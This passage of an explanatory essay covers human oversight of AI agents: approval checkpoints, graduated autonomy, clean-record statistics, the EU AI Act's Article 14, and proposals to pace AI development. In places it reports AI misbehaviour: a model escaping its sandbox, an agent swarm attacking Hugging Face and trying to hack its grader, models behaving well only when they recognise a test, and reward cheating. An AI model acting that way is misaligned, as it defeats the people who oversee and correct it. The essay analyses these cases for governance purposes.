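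Letting an agent continue with other tasks while it waits for approval works only if those tasks don't depend on the decision. If the agent calculated next month's payslips using an unapproved holiday-pay rule, rejecting the rule would mean redoing them, and the engineer reviewing it might feel pressured to approve it. Circumstances can also change during the wait. An employee may have left the company by the time someone approves her bonus, so the system should check the facts again just before it acts.

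### Undo

If an action can be undone, a mistake costs less, so the agent needs to ask less often. Suppose a quick undo cuts the cost of a wrong fix from $500 to $50. A 2% risk of a wrong fix then costs $1 on average, less than the $4 for asking, so the agent should ask only when the risk is above 8%.

But an undo button helps only if someone notices the fault in time. If engineers notice 60% of faults early enough and the rest still cost $500 each, the average loss is $230. A 2% risk then has an expected cost of $4.60, so the agent should ask after all. Better fault detection can therefore spare engineers more interruptions than a faster undo button.

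Companies can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible by delaying it. If the payroll system held each payment file for two hours before sending it to the bank, an engineer could withdraw a bad one. The delay would matter little for wages due the next day, though it wouldn't suit an emergency payment. The agent must not be able to shorten the delay or delete the earlier version of the data, since either would let it make its mistakes permanent.

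### Helping the overseer

Every checkpoint relies on a person to make a good decision, and that person may be tired, rushed or already persuaded. Mitchell and colleagues list many aids for overseers but don't test any of them. Most of the aids draw on earlier research, and two of those described below are new proposals from the paper.

| Aid | Use at the payroll company | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
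| Automated checks before human review | software rejects fixes that break known tax rules | in Anthropic's figures, an automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did |
| Planted faults | engineers who miss several get a break or retraining | airport data support them as a measure of detection, not as a way to improve it |
| Recording one's own view first | an engineer chooses a reading of the tax rule before seeing the agent's | earlier research on AI-assisted decisions |
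| Rotation | engineers alternate between reviewing fixes and writing them | earlier research on people who monitor automated systems |
| Tracking requests for evidence | the company checks whether engineers ask for more information when stakes rise | new proposal, untested |
| Comparing the agent's style with reviewers' fatigue | the company checks whether summaries become more confident as engineers tire | new proposal, untested |

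Recording one's own view first could weaken the kind of influence the agent had in the trial with 50 analysts. The benefit may be limited, because those analysts often gave up opinions they already held, but a written record would at least let the company see how often its engineers change their minds. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI, so people may also resist this kind of aid.

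Other suggestions require less effort per decision. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the related changes together, so that an engineer sees how they interact. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers should not benefit from approval, and that companies should drop targets that reward volume. This is sensible, since an engineer whose bonus depends on the number of fixes released has a reason to approve them however the interface is designed.

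The payroll company could test some of these aids itself. For example, it could randomly assign half its reviews to engineers who must record their own view first, and compare what share of the planted faults each group catches. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 75%, it would need about 150 planted faults in each group.

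## Who decides when a system may be given more autonomy?

The companies that build and use AI agents decide how much autonomy most of them get. The usual advice is to extend it gradually as an agent proves reliable. This works well where mistakes are common enough to count and easy to repair, but a company can seldom collect enough evidence to rule out rare disasters. Some laws and military rules require human oversight however reliable a system has been, though their wording leaves the organisations they bind a lot of discretion.

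### Earning autonomy

*Graduated autonomy* means relaxing approval requirements step by step as a system proves reliable. An international group of experts convened by Singapore in 2026 recommends it for AI agents because people can't approve every action when agents take long chains of them. The group wants developers to use data on an agent's actual performance to decide when it needs less approval, rather than grant autonomy by default.

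The payroll company could start by requiring approval for every fix. After the agent has made a few hundred spelling corrections without a mistake, the company might let it make those without approval, and later do the same for screen layouts and perhaps for routine tax updates. The company would base each step on the agent's record with that kind of work.

Some actions should probably keep their approval step. In its governance framework for agents, the Singaporean agency IMDA asks organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval. It gives four reasons for a checkpoint: the stakes are high, the action is irreversible, the agent is behaving unusually, or the user has set a limit. On this approach, an irreversible payment would still need approval even if the agent had already made a thousand payments without error.

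A record of good performance also doesn't show whether people can still control the system. The payroll agent might make 3,000 fixes without a mistake while its engineers forget how to undo a release. *Incremental Autonomy* (Rovatsos, 2022), a proposal from the University of Edinburgh, would have engineers raise a system's autonomy in steps while rigorously checking that its users can still control it. The payroll company could do this by running a stop drill before each step and postponing the step if the drill went badly.

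Rovatsos also warns that two skills can interact when engineers combine them. A walking robot that gains arms to carry fragile objects may have to walk more slowly and keep further away from obstacles. Similarly, an agent with a good record of writing fixes and of scheduling payments would still need a new test before it did both. Rovatsos doesn't think users have to understand everything inside a system to control it, which is realistic. But the proposal is an early vision and doesn't specify the tests or what would count as passing them.

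The Singapore group advises that the developer build ways for an agent to pause and ask, and that the company using the agent choose how closely to watch it. Both usually benefit from more autonomy and can increase it without an outsider's agreement. The group acknowledges that regulation has not kept up with how companies grant and adjust autonomy.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue *autonomy certificates*, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate on their five-level scale of user roles. The issuer could be a government agency, a nonprofit such as METR or a private company.

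To get a certificate, a developer submits a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The payroll agent's developer might apply for level 4, at which a user approves consequential actions. The certifier then runs its own private tests, for example to check whether the agent stops for approval before releasing a fix. If the agent passes, the developer gets a certificate that other developers and their agents can read. If it fails, the developer can revise the agent or the case and try again.

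The certificate covers one agent in one setting. Changing the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment can invalidate the certificate, because the agent may then behave differently towards its user. For example, a new tool that can alter a database creates new situations in which the agent ought to ask the user. The developer must then apply again, though the certifier could handle minor updates quickly. Developers who update their agents every week would want nearly every update to count as minor, so it would matter a lot who decides which updates are minor.

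A more basic limitation is that the certificate shows how autonomous an agent is, not whether that much autonomy is safe. The payroll agent could stop for approval at all the right moments and still propose wrong tax rules. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can make money alone and one that needs only a simple approval may be about equally risky. They suggest that a developer could include the autonomy case in a broader *safety case*, an argument that the system is safe for a particular use. Someone would still have to decide which level of autonomy is acceptable for payroll.

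### How long must a clean record be?

Suppose the payroll company will let the agent release fixes alone once it is confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 cause a serious error. If each run is independent and fails with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

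After n runs without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, that limit is about 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 clean runs.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at 60 fixes per working day |
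|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 week |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 200 years |

The agent could therefore qualify to correct spelling within about a week, but nobody could show in the same way that it will almost never send everyone's wages to the wrong accounts.

Good agents can also fail the test. An agent that fails once in 100,000 runs is ten times better than the company requires, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs. After a single failure, the company would need about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim.

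A company in a hurry might restart the count after each failure, which would ruin the test. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing any particular 300 runs without a failure. But if the count restarts after every failure, the agent will reach 300 in a row after about 1,900 runs on average, or less than seven weeks at 60 fixes a day. The company should set the number of runs in advance and count every failure. The result would be more credible if an outsider kept the record.

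Reviewers may also count a run as "clean" because they missed a failure. If they catch a share d of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 3/(d × n). If they catch 60%, the company would need 50,000 clean runs to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. Human review caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in the Claude Code figures described earlier, and at that rate the company would need about 220,000. The company could estimate d by planting faults and measuring the share that reviewers catch.

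### Why a good record may not carry over

The formula assumes that past runs are independent and resemble future ones. If the 30,000 fixes came in batches of ten nearly identical ones, they might count as only 3,000 independent runs, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 but not a lower one.

Updates are a bigger problem because, strictly speaking, a new model starts without a record. If the payroll company changed its model every four months, the agent would make about 5,000 fixes between changes, and its record would never rule out failure rates lower than about 1 in 1,700. Discarding the whole record after a small update seems too strict, but the formula can't show how much of it to keep. The company could give the new model thousands of old bug reports and check the results within days. This is worth doing, though it tests the model only on situations that have already come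 up.

Agents can also fail when they move to a new setting. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes trials in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop. At first the shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. Months later, with better models and a second agent as chief executive, the shop did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Its improved results at Anthropic would have been a poor reason to trust it with another company's money.

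Removing the approval step changes the conditions the agent works under. While engineers approve every fix, they may correct the agent's small mistakes before these grow, and customers never see the fixes that engineers reject. The company should therefore count the fixes as the agent first proposed them, including those that were rejected. Even this record comes from a period of supervision, so it may not predict what will happen without it.

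This matters most if a model can tell when people are testing or watching it. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well when it does. 30,000 clean tests then provide no more evidence about its ordinary behaviour than 3,000 clean tests it didn't recognise. If it recognises every test, they provide almost none. The Singapore group counts test awareness among the model tendencies that evaluations now need to withstand.

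Because of these problems, a company that relaxes approval should keep checking and decide in advance what would make it reverse the decision. Suppose the payroll engineers keep reviewing a random 5% of the agent's 60 daily fixes, or three a day. If an update raised the failure rate to 2%, they would take about 17 days on average to find the first failure, even if they recognised every one they saw. By then, the agent would have released about 1,000 fixes, about 20 of them faulty. Random checks are useful but slow, so the company also needs alarms for harm that requires an immediate response, such as a sudden drop in many people's pay.

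### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The law can require human oversight before a system has a track record. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, and the oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who can get a loan, and safety components in robot-assisted surgery.

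According to the European Commission's text of Article 14, the company that provides the system must enable the people who oversee it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
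- intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border authorities and some others where it would be disproportionate.

Article 14 comes close to requiring balance, because it calls for stronger oversight of more autonomous systems, all else being equal. But it doesn't specify how much stronger, or how many errors an overseer must catch, so two companies could give the same agent very different oversight and both claim to comply.

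The duty also doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. High-risk systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid major design changes later, even ones that would make oversight easier.

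The EU justified the delay partly by pointing out that the technical standards and national bodies needed to apply the rules were late. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are more cosmetic than substantive and only postpone the problem. The delay may be sensible if companies would otherwise have to guess what compliance means, but it leaves people without the rules' protection for longer.

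Even when Article 14 applies, companies will make most of the decisions. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, providers mainly judge for themselves whether their system is high-risk, which duties apply and whether they have met them. They don't need a regulator's approval before selling a system, and only some systems need an outside assessment.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its intended use rather than its autonomy. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but not one that writes and deploys code. An agent that only fixes bugs in payroll software would therefore probably fall outside Article 14, even if it worked alone and could leave thousands of people unpaid. A less autonomous tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter would fall under Article 14.

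Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap between the duties of companies that provide systems and the duties of companies that use them. The provider must design oversight measures and explain them to its customers. The customers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people and suspend the system if serious risks appear, but Gardhouse and colleagues think nothing clearly requires customers to implement the provider's more complex measures. A court might well read the duty to follow instructions more strictly. If it didn't, customers could leave a provider's approval screen switched off, however well it was designed.

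### Human judgment over weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense has a comparable rule for weapons. Its *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't cover cyber operations, unarmed vehicles or mines, so an AI agent that broke into an enemy's computers by itself would fall outside it.

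"Appropriate" is as open to interpretation as the AI Act's "commensurate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it a flexible term, because no fixed level of judgment suits every case. The directive therefore doesn't require a person to approve each strike. This flexibility makes sense for a ship that has seconds to shoot down a missile, but it also lets the department decide how much judgment is enough.

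The weapons rule has stricter evidence requirements than Article 14. In announcing the 2023 version, the U.S. Department of Defense said that a weapon must have demonstrated its performance and reliability under realistic conditions. Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Article 14 is more specific about what overseers must be able to do, but the AI Act doesn't apply to military systems.

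Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the ambiguous wording of the 2012 version. It also pointed out that the directive allows sales to other countries, after which the United States would no longer have exclusive control over the weapons. A buyer could apply its own idea of appropriate judgment.

The department can rewrite its own directive, so Congress may put the rule into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft to do so in June 2026. The draft would also require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Such a law would be harder to weaken than a directive, though it would keep the word "appropriate".

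### Can oversight rules do harm?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. A welfare office might defend an unreliable algorithm by pointing to the official who checks its decisions, even if she rarely notices its mistakes. The evidence on automation bias makes this a serious objection. An ineffective safeguard can be worse than none if it leads people to accept a system they would otherwise reject.

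One reply is that the AI Act doesn't rely on oversight alone. High-risk systems must also meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and risk management, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain once these are met. But the strength of this reply depends on the testing behind it. A regulator that accepts a checklist would be making the mistake Green describes. The experiments that Langer and colleagues discuss could show whether overseers catch errors. Green wants government agencies to provide evidence that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. This seems right, and it would suit private companies too.

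The legal scholar Melanie Fink worries that overseers may absorb the blame for failures they could not prevent. Suppose the payroll agent releases a bad fix at night and the money leaves within two seconds. The engineer on call is easy to blame because the company's policy names her as the overseer.

The AI Act offers some protection against this in high-risk uses, since the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the company using it must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. An engineer who had no time to act could point to these duties, but she would need evidence that an ordinary log may not provide. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, points out that a log of what an agent did, when, and whether it had permission can't show whether a person could have intervened. To show that, the record must also include who had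 the authority to stop the action at that moment and how long they had to do it.

Janssen says such a record is necessary but not sufficient, because a company could still falsify it or leave things out. He plans to test the idea by giving expert panels different kinds of record, but hasn't reported any results. Even so, writing down the two-second window would take little effort and make the engineer much harder to blame.

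The broadest objection is that autonomous agents and oversight duties are incompatible, which Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) call the "human oversight paradox" in *Global AI Governance Overview*. Gardhouse and colleagues give more specific reasons. Besides the familiar problems of speed, irreversible actions and cost, they point out that someone must specify in advance what should trigger an automatic kill switch, which is hard when an agent keeps meeting new situations.

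These problems are real, but most of them are reasons to design agents differently. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. A trigger can respond to harm even if no one foresaw its cause, and the delay on payments described earlier gives an engineer time to withdraw them. Oversight of this kind slows an agent only in a few places.

Some agents may remain impossible to oversee properly. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This conflict with the law is a good reason not to use such an agent to decide who gets a job or a loan. A company that wants to use one should have to make its behaviour traceable first, even if that means using a slower, more predictable system in the meantime.

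## Should AI development wait until human control catches up?

Slowing AI development makes sense if oversight improves in the time gained and competitors slow down too, but neither is certain. By December 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for limits on the pace of development, but their companies disagreed about what to measure and had no agreed way to enforce a limit.

The usual word for this is *pacing*, which means slowing or stopping development at agreed points until developers show that their safeguards are adequate.

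### From permissions to capability

A permission limits one system in one place. The payroll company can stop its agent from changing bank details, but it can't decide how capable the next model will be, and another company may give the same model far more access. Permissions also fail if a model can hack its way around them. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running code safely. Limits on capability apply earlier, when a developer decides whether to train or release a stronger model.

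AI companies already tie capability to safeguards in their safety policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with a basic technical background create biological weapons. To test for this capability, researchers can have novices simulate the main steps of an attack with and without the model and compare how often they succeed.

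These policies contain *if-then commitments*, which require the developer to have the safeguards in place if a model reaches the threshold. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that 16 companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The approach suits people who disagree about how fast AI will improve, because the safeguards are due only once a model reaches the threshold. But it depends on accurate tests. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing a model partly by showing an upper limit on the risk it poses. A score of 98% on a hard test shows that a model is capable but doesn't show the limit of its ability.

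Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes a large enough speed-up or only expects one. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Acting on a forecast is sensible, because a company that waits until it observes the acceleration may have little time left to respond. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast, so such a threshold relies heavily on the company's own judgment.

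In 2024, researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory proposed a more general principle, the "AI-45° Law". They argued that development should follow the 45-degree line on a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, so that the two advance together. This is close to balance as defined here. But as a rule it has the same difficulty as the oversight gap. Neither axis has a natural unit, so stretching the safety scale can make a shallow line look like 45 degrees.

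### OpenAI's proposal

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes their two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer must show it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it.

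They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a good place to start, since oversight requires knowing what a system is doing, and AISI has found that frontier models are getting harder to monitor. If developers took the condition seriously, it might constrain them quite soon.

The scheme resembles graduated autonomy, applied to the whole industry instead of one payroll agent. But nobody has a track record of supervising superintelligence, and people might not be able to repair an early mistake.

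OpenAI has stopped work before. Altman and Brockman say that in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". In August, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that two developments showed growing risks. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy.

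These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a while despite commercial pressure. They are weaker evidence that a shared limit would work, because OpenAI chose for itself when to stop and resume.

Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) concludes that the proposal amounts to no limits. That is too harsh on the principle but fair to the current text, since no model can exceed a limit that has no number. The word "evolving" is also a risk. Limits should change as safeguards improve, but a company close to a limit will be tempted to conclude that its safeguards have improved enough to justify raising it.

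### How perplexity works

Limiting AI development requires a way to measure progress, and OpenAI prefers perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts data. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a way to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict a huge body of data. If so, a measure of prediction tracks general progress better than a test of any one skill.

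During pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 to the next three tokens, its perplexity is about 2.5, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among two and a half equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss, which is about 0.92 in this example.

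*OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested its models on its internal source code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists several of the results. The last two columns below follow from the loss, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
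|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

Small changes in the loss can therefore accompany large changes in what models can do, which makes it hard to choose a limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's forecast for 0.68–0.70 might justify a limit at 0.72, but the forecast extends a trend from only a few models. The loss also isn't calibrated to human ability, so a loss of 0.70 doesn't show how far a model exceeds people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit.

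Limiting perplexity still has an advantage over the older idea of limiting computing power. Developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same amount of computing, so a fixed limit on computing would allow steadily stronger models. A limit on perplexity would account for those efficiency gains in pretraining. Cotra, quoted in the same post, calls perplexity a natural measure to track and limit.

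### What a limit on perplexity would miss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The main one is that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. This stage teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives Kaplan's examples, with scores on a capability index called AECI:

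| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either but scored 12 points below o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

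OpenAI's longer record supports Kaplan. According to thezvi, the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress came from later stages of training. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 might have had little effect until late 2025. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so a limit would have more effect now.

Part of that flat stretch may come from how loss is measured. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, after GPT-4. If a model's total loss on a 100-token passage is 80, its loss per token is 0.80. If a new tokenizer splits the same passage into 80 tokens, the loss per token rises to 1.00, although the model predicts the passage equally well. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's figures correct for this. Each developer also measures loss with its own code, so Kaplan warns that outsiders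 can compare only the slopes of the companies' curves.

The second drawback is that companies could manipulate the number, because this limit, unlike most tests, gives them a reason to score badly. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. A less extreme version would also work. If a model with a loss of 0.76 gave the right token a probability of one in a million once in every hundred tokens, its loss would rise to about 0.89, close to GPT-4's. An auditor would probably catch such a crude trick, but Kaplan points out that ordinary choices about training data and test format also change the number.

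A more accurate model can also have worse perplexity without any manipulation. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that this can happen, because perplexity also depends on confidence. For example, if two models each choose between two answers, one might be right 80% of the time and always 95% confident, while the other is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident. The first has a loss of 0.64 and the second 0.61, so the less accurate model scores better because the first is overconfident.

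Kaplan's third drawback is the most important for human control. If a limit stops companies from lowering the loss further, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, while reinforcement learning often rewards it for getting results. A model can then learn to cheat to get the reward, and a more capable model will find more ways to cheat. A badly designed limit could therefore leave people with less control over models that are just as capable.

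Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit based on perplexity alone, and by his own account Pachocki proposed limits based on loss and other measurements. The two men disagree less than it may appear. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic already publishes the share of its AI research that AI leads, and Kaplan offers to share data with OpenAI and others.

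The ability to evade monitoring is the most relevant of these measures, because two equally capable models may differ greatly in how hard they are to oversee. It is also the hardest measure to trust, since a model that could evade a monitor might hide that ability during a test. Perplexity is a useful addition because it doesn't depend on whether a model shows its full ability in an agentic task. A large fall in perplexity would be a good reason to test a model more thoroughly, even if its other scores were reassuring.

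### How much would a cap slow progress?

Ivanov estimated how much models improve without any change in perplexity. He used 19 *open-weight* reasoning models, whose developers publish the models' internal numbers so that anyone can run them. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of each underlying pretrained model in a way that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, then fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and its release date:

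score = a − b × loss + c × date

Here c, the yearly improvement among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so improvement at the same loss was 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

If the same held under a cap, a year's worth of improvement would take nearly two years. Ivanov describes this slowdown as the most a cap could achieve, because developers who could no longer lower their perplexity would move money and staff to other methods, which would then probably improve faster than they did in his data. He also doubts that the result necessarily carries over to the leading closed models. OpenAI's flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 supports that doubt, because progress during that period depended much less on pretraining.

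One criticism of OpenAI's figures looks weaker after this study. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about catastrophic risks, had objected that a test on source code would make recent models look better than they are, because their developers train them on more code. Ivanov got similar results with code, web pages and a mixture of other texts.

Slowing AI development to half speed could still be worthwhile. Suppose the oversight needed and the oversight achieved both start at 100. If the need doubles every year as models improve, while the oversight achieved grows by 50% a year, they reach 400 and 225 after two years. If a cap made the need double every two years instead, it would reach only 200, and the 225 achieved would be enough. But researchers may need new models to learn how to oversee them, so a slowdown could delay their work too. If the oversight achieved then grew by only 30% a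 year, it would reach 169, which is less than the 200 needed. Whether a slowdown lets oversight keep up therefore depends on how much people can learn from the models they already have.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal now because today's models show many of the problems that researchers need to solve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, and studying the risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

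Two developments changed Amodei's mind about how fast AI should advance. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. This process, called *recursive self-improvement*, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the Hugging Face incident. In Amodei's account, a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6–12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

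The incident is good evidence that agents can work together to evade their limits. The forecast is much less certain, because it assumes such swarms will improve faster than defenders do. Still, a developer could think a few extra months of work on containment are worthwhile without finding the forecast likely.

Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen in strict order. Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees'. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed to the first step and says it has begun working with such evaluators.

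In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for pacing AI development, by which he means taking enough time over safeguards without halting all training or technical progress. He calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable. He outlines legislation that would require risk assessment, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, along with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and measures to pace the frontier.

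During a slowdown of fixed length, a company can let the time pass and change little. OpenAI's thresholds are better in this respect because a developer would have to produce evidence before moving on. But nobody knows how long that would take, and a company that expected to wait for years would have a strong reason to accept weak evidence. Even Anthropic can't yet say what good evidence would look like. According to oaoage, Kaplan's post acknowledges that there is not yet a solid science of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

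### Aguirre's case for not building some systems

The physicist Anthony Aguirre goes further in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), arguing that people should not build systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, at least until they know how to do so safely. He thinks a system with all three would be inherently uncontrollable, because people could neither understand nor predict it. He proposes building "Tool AI" instead, which can be extremely capable but does not combine all three.

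Aguirre distinguishes autonomy from capability, which allows a choice that a limit on perplexity doesn't. A system for designing medicines could be superhuman but narrow, and a general system could be very knowledgeable but unable to act without a person. The payroll company would probably lose little, since its agent doesn't need to know how to run a laboratory.

Unpredictability alone doesn't make a system uncontrollable, so the argument has a gap. Nobody can predict the moves of a strong chess program, but anyone can switch it off. That gap is smaller for a system that acts in the world, understands its off switch and can work out how to avoid being switched off. In the experiments by Engels and colleagues, overseers lost to much stronger opponents most of the time in three of the four games. Those results don't prove that control is impossible, but they put the burden of showing that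 it is possible on anyone who wants to build such a system.

Tool AI may also be hard to keep as a tool. A developer can turn a general model that only answers questions into an agent by adding software that acts on its answers, and changing a single setting can remove the need for human approval. Rules against high autonomy would therefore have to cover the many companies that use models as well as the few that train them.

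Aguirre proposes standard accounting of the computing used to train and run models, with hard caps on both. The caps would need regular tightening as developers learned to do more with less computing. He also wants strict liability for harm from systems that have all three properties, which means that developers would pay even if they had not been careless. More limited systems would get protection from that liability, giving companies a financial reason to build them.

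Aguirre would leave open building more powerful and independent systems later, if humanity as a whole chose to, so he and Amodei disagree mostly about what should happen in the meantime. Amodei expects careful companies to make such systems safe while progress continues, but Aguirre wants proof of safety before anyone builds one. Aguirre also argues that many dangers, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, would remain even if AI reliably did what people wanted, so a successful safety test wouldn't address them.

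### Competition, lost benefits and enforcement

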